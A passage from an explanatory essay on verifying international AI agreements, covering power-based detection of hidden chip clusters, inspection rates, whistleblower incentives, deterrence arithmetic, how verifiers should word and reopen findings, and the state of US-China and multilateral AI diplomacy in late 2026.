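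Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips. Parshall answers that few of them use it as steadily as chips do. A cheat could hide that steady use by putting the chips behind the meter of a large factory or office. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask a 16-chip cluster, so inspectors would have to visit a random selection of them.

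If a secret training run uses s sites and inspectors visit a fraction f of the possible hosts, the chance that they miss every site is (1 − f)ˢ. The table shows Parshall's estimates for a two-year run. The formula gives the share of hosts inspectors would have to visit for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site.

| Arithmetic operations in the run | Secret 16-chip sites | Share of hosts to visit in two years | Inspections a year |
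|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 0.2% | 267 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2.3% | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 21% | 24,112 |

Large runs are the easiest to catch because they need so many sites. A big agency could manage even the inspections in the last row, since the US workplace safety regulator carries out about 30,000 a year. But as training methods improve, a dangerous model needs less computing, and each time the amount falls to a tenth, inspectors have to make roughly ten times as many visits, even if nobody gets better at hiding. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and two 16-chip sites could complete a run of that size in the two years. By the same formula, inspectors would have to visit 78 per cent of the hosts, or about 90,000 a year.

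Parshall also assumes that inspectors who visit the right site always find the chips, that the chips run on power from the grid, and that nobody falsifies the meter readings. Those assumptions are fairly reasonable when a government is policing companies on its own territory. They are much weaker when the government is the suspect, as Syria's was, because it can control the utility and the meters, and could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

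### Asking the people who know

An undeclared AI project needs people to buy the chips, install them and run the training. Intelligence agencies can look for these people without a government's consent, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But an agency may refuse to reveal its source, in which case other governments cannot check its claim.

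Small research projects would be especially hard to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, though researchers need many more chips to test whether an idea works at scale.

Employees may be willing to report what inspectors cannot see. Suppose 300 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 95 per cent. If only 30 people know, the chance falls to 26 per cent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, but a government with a secret project would pick fewer people, choose them for loyalty and watch them closely. AI systems are also doing more of the research,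 so future projects may need fewer people.

Rewards and protection could make each person more likely to report. Scher points to the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send staff to a building that inspectors control, and that every visit last the same amount of time, so that an employer cannot tell who has reported something.

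A good tip could lead to an inspection. Scher suggests international search warrants, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which have never been used, as a precedent. Whoever requested a warrant would have to name a place, as they would for a challenge inspection. The evidence would also be easier to move than a chemical plant, because 16 H100 chips fit in two servers, which a van could take away.

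Each method can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests, for example, that a whistleblower could explain a financial transaction that auditors had found but did not understand. A company that hid its chips underground would need builders and electricians, any of whom might talk. But combining methods helps less against a state that controls the utility, the customs service and the police, because such a state can defeat several methods at once.

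### Deterring what inspectors cannot exclude

These methods cannot prove that a declaration is complete, but they can make hiding chips more expensive and riskier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. A cheat who avoided large data centres by using 131 small sites would need 131 willing hosts and technicians to keep the machines running. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that inspectors don't have to make every violation impossible, because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to consider how likely it is to be caught and what the consequences would be.

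Under Parshall's rule, a rational cheat goes ahead only if the chance of detection is below the gain from cheating divided by the gain plus the penalty. If the gain is 50 and the penalty 100, a detection chance of just over 33 per cent is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is 900 and the penalty is still 100, the chance has to be above 90 per cent. Partial verification therefore works best against someone who wants a modest advantage. It may fail against a government that expects a secret model to give it a lasting lead over every rival, which is probably the case that worries other governments most.

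Deterrence also depends on whether cheaters are punished when they are caught. Suppose the gain from cheating is still 50, but a powerful ally can block the penalty four times out of five. The expected penalty drops from 100 to 20, and inspectors need a detection chance of more than 71 per cent to deter cheating. Russia's veto protected Syria in this way. China and the United States also have vetoes, so the Security Council could not punish either of them for hiding chips.

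In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement in which China and the United States would declare their large training runs to each other. He wants them to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Each country could impose trade penalties by itself, so the other could not veto them. But a country that needs no one else's consent to punish its rival might do so on thin evidence, as the United States did in Iraq. A joint technical body should at least have to publish its findings before either country imposes penalties.

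The response would also have to be quick. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning". By then nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

Better detection also exposes more secrets, because inspectors who see how a country uses its chips learn about its military and commercial projects. Daley expects this to produce a cycle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access. He suggests that inspectors design their tools to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, but he doubts that this would fully break the cycle.

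### Wording a finding

In 2014 the OPCW was careful to refer to Syria's "declared" chemicals, but politicians sometimes dropped the word. An AI verifier could make that omission harder by stating in the same sentence what its inspectors had not checked. For the sample of 300 chips, it might report that at most about 1 per cent of the declared chips did not comply with the rules, and that it did not know whether the company had any undeclared chips.

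It could also publish how much it might have missed. The public would learn much more from a statement that inspectors would probably have found a hidden site with 10,000 chips, but not one with 1,000, than from a statement that they found no hidden sites. Inspectors can truthfully report "no evidence" of smuggling whether they have searched everywhere or barely looked.

The verifier should leave governments to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. He argues that neither number came from a seismologist and that each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would accept. If an AI verifier simply called a state "compliant", it would make that decision for everyone else.

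### Reopening a closed file

A finding about AI should carry a date because it can become obsolete even if the facts it reports don't change. If inspectors ruled out hidden sites of 10,000 chips in 2026 and a dangerous model needed only 1,000 by 2028, the old finding would offer little reassurance. Inspectors should look again whenever estimates of the computing power needed for such a model fall substantially, even if nobody suspects a violation.

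The Security Council is a poor model for deciding who can reopen a case, because a single veto could keep Iraq's case open or protect Syria from the consequences of its incomplete declaration. A better rule might let the verifier's technical staff reopen a question without a vote if they received a new document, an unexplained shipping record or a credible report from an employee. Governments could ask them to reopen a question, but would have to provide something specific enough to check, so that a state couldn't keep a rival under suspicion by repeating an old accusation.

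Inspectors who reopen a file should begin with questions. Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous evidence first with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive inspection. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that a company or state switch off some or all of its declared AI chips during the investigation. That would stop a violation on those chips, at a high cost to an innocent owner, but it would not affect chips in an undeclared warehouse. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a cheat cannot safely combine many small, ambiguous violations into a large one.

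### What governments have agreed so far

No international agreement appears to require states or companies to declare their AI chips, data centres or models to inspectors. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November President Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

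Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments have not yet said whether the framework would include declarations, or whether inspectors could look for omissions.
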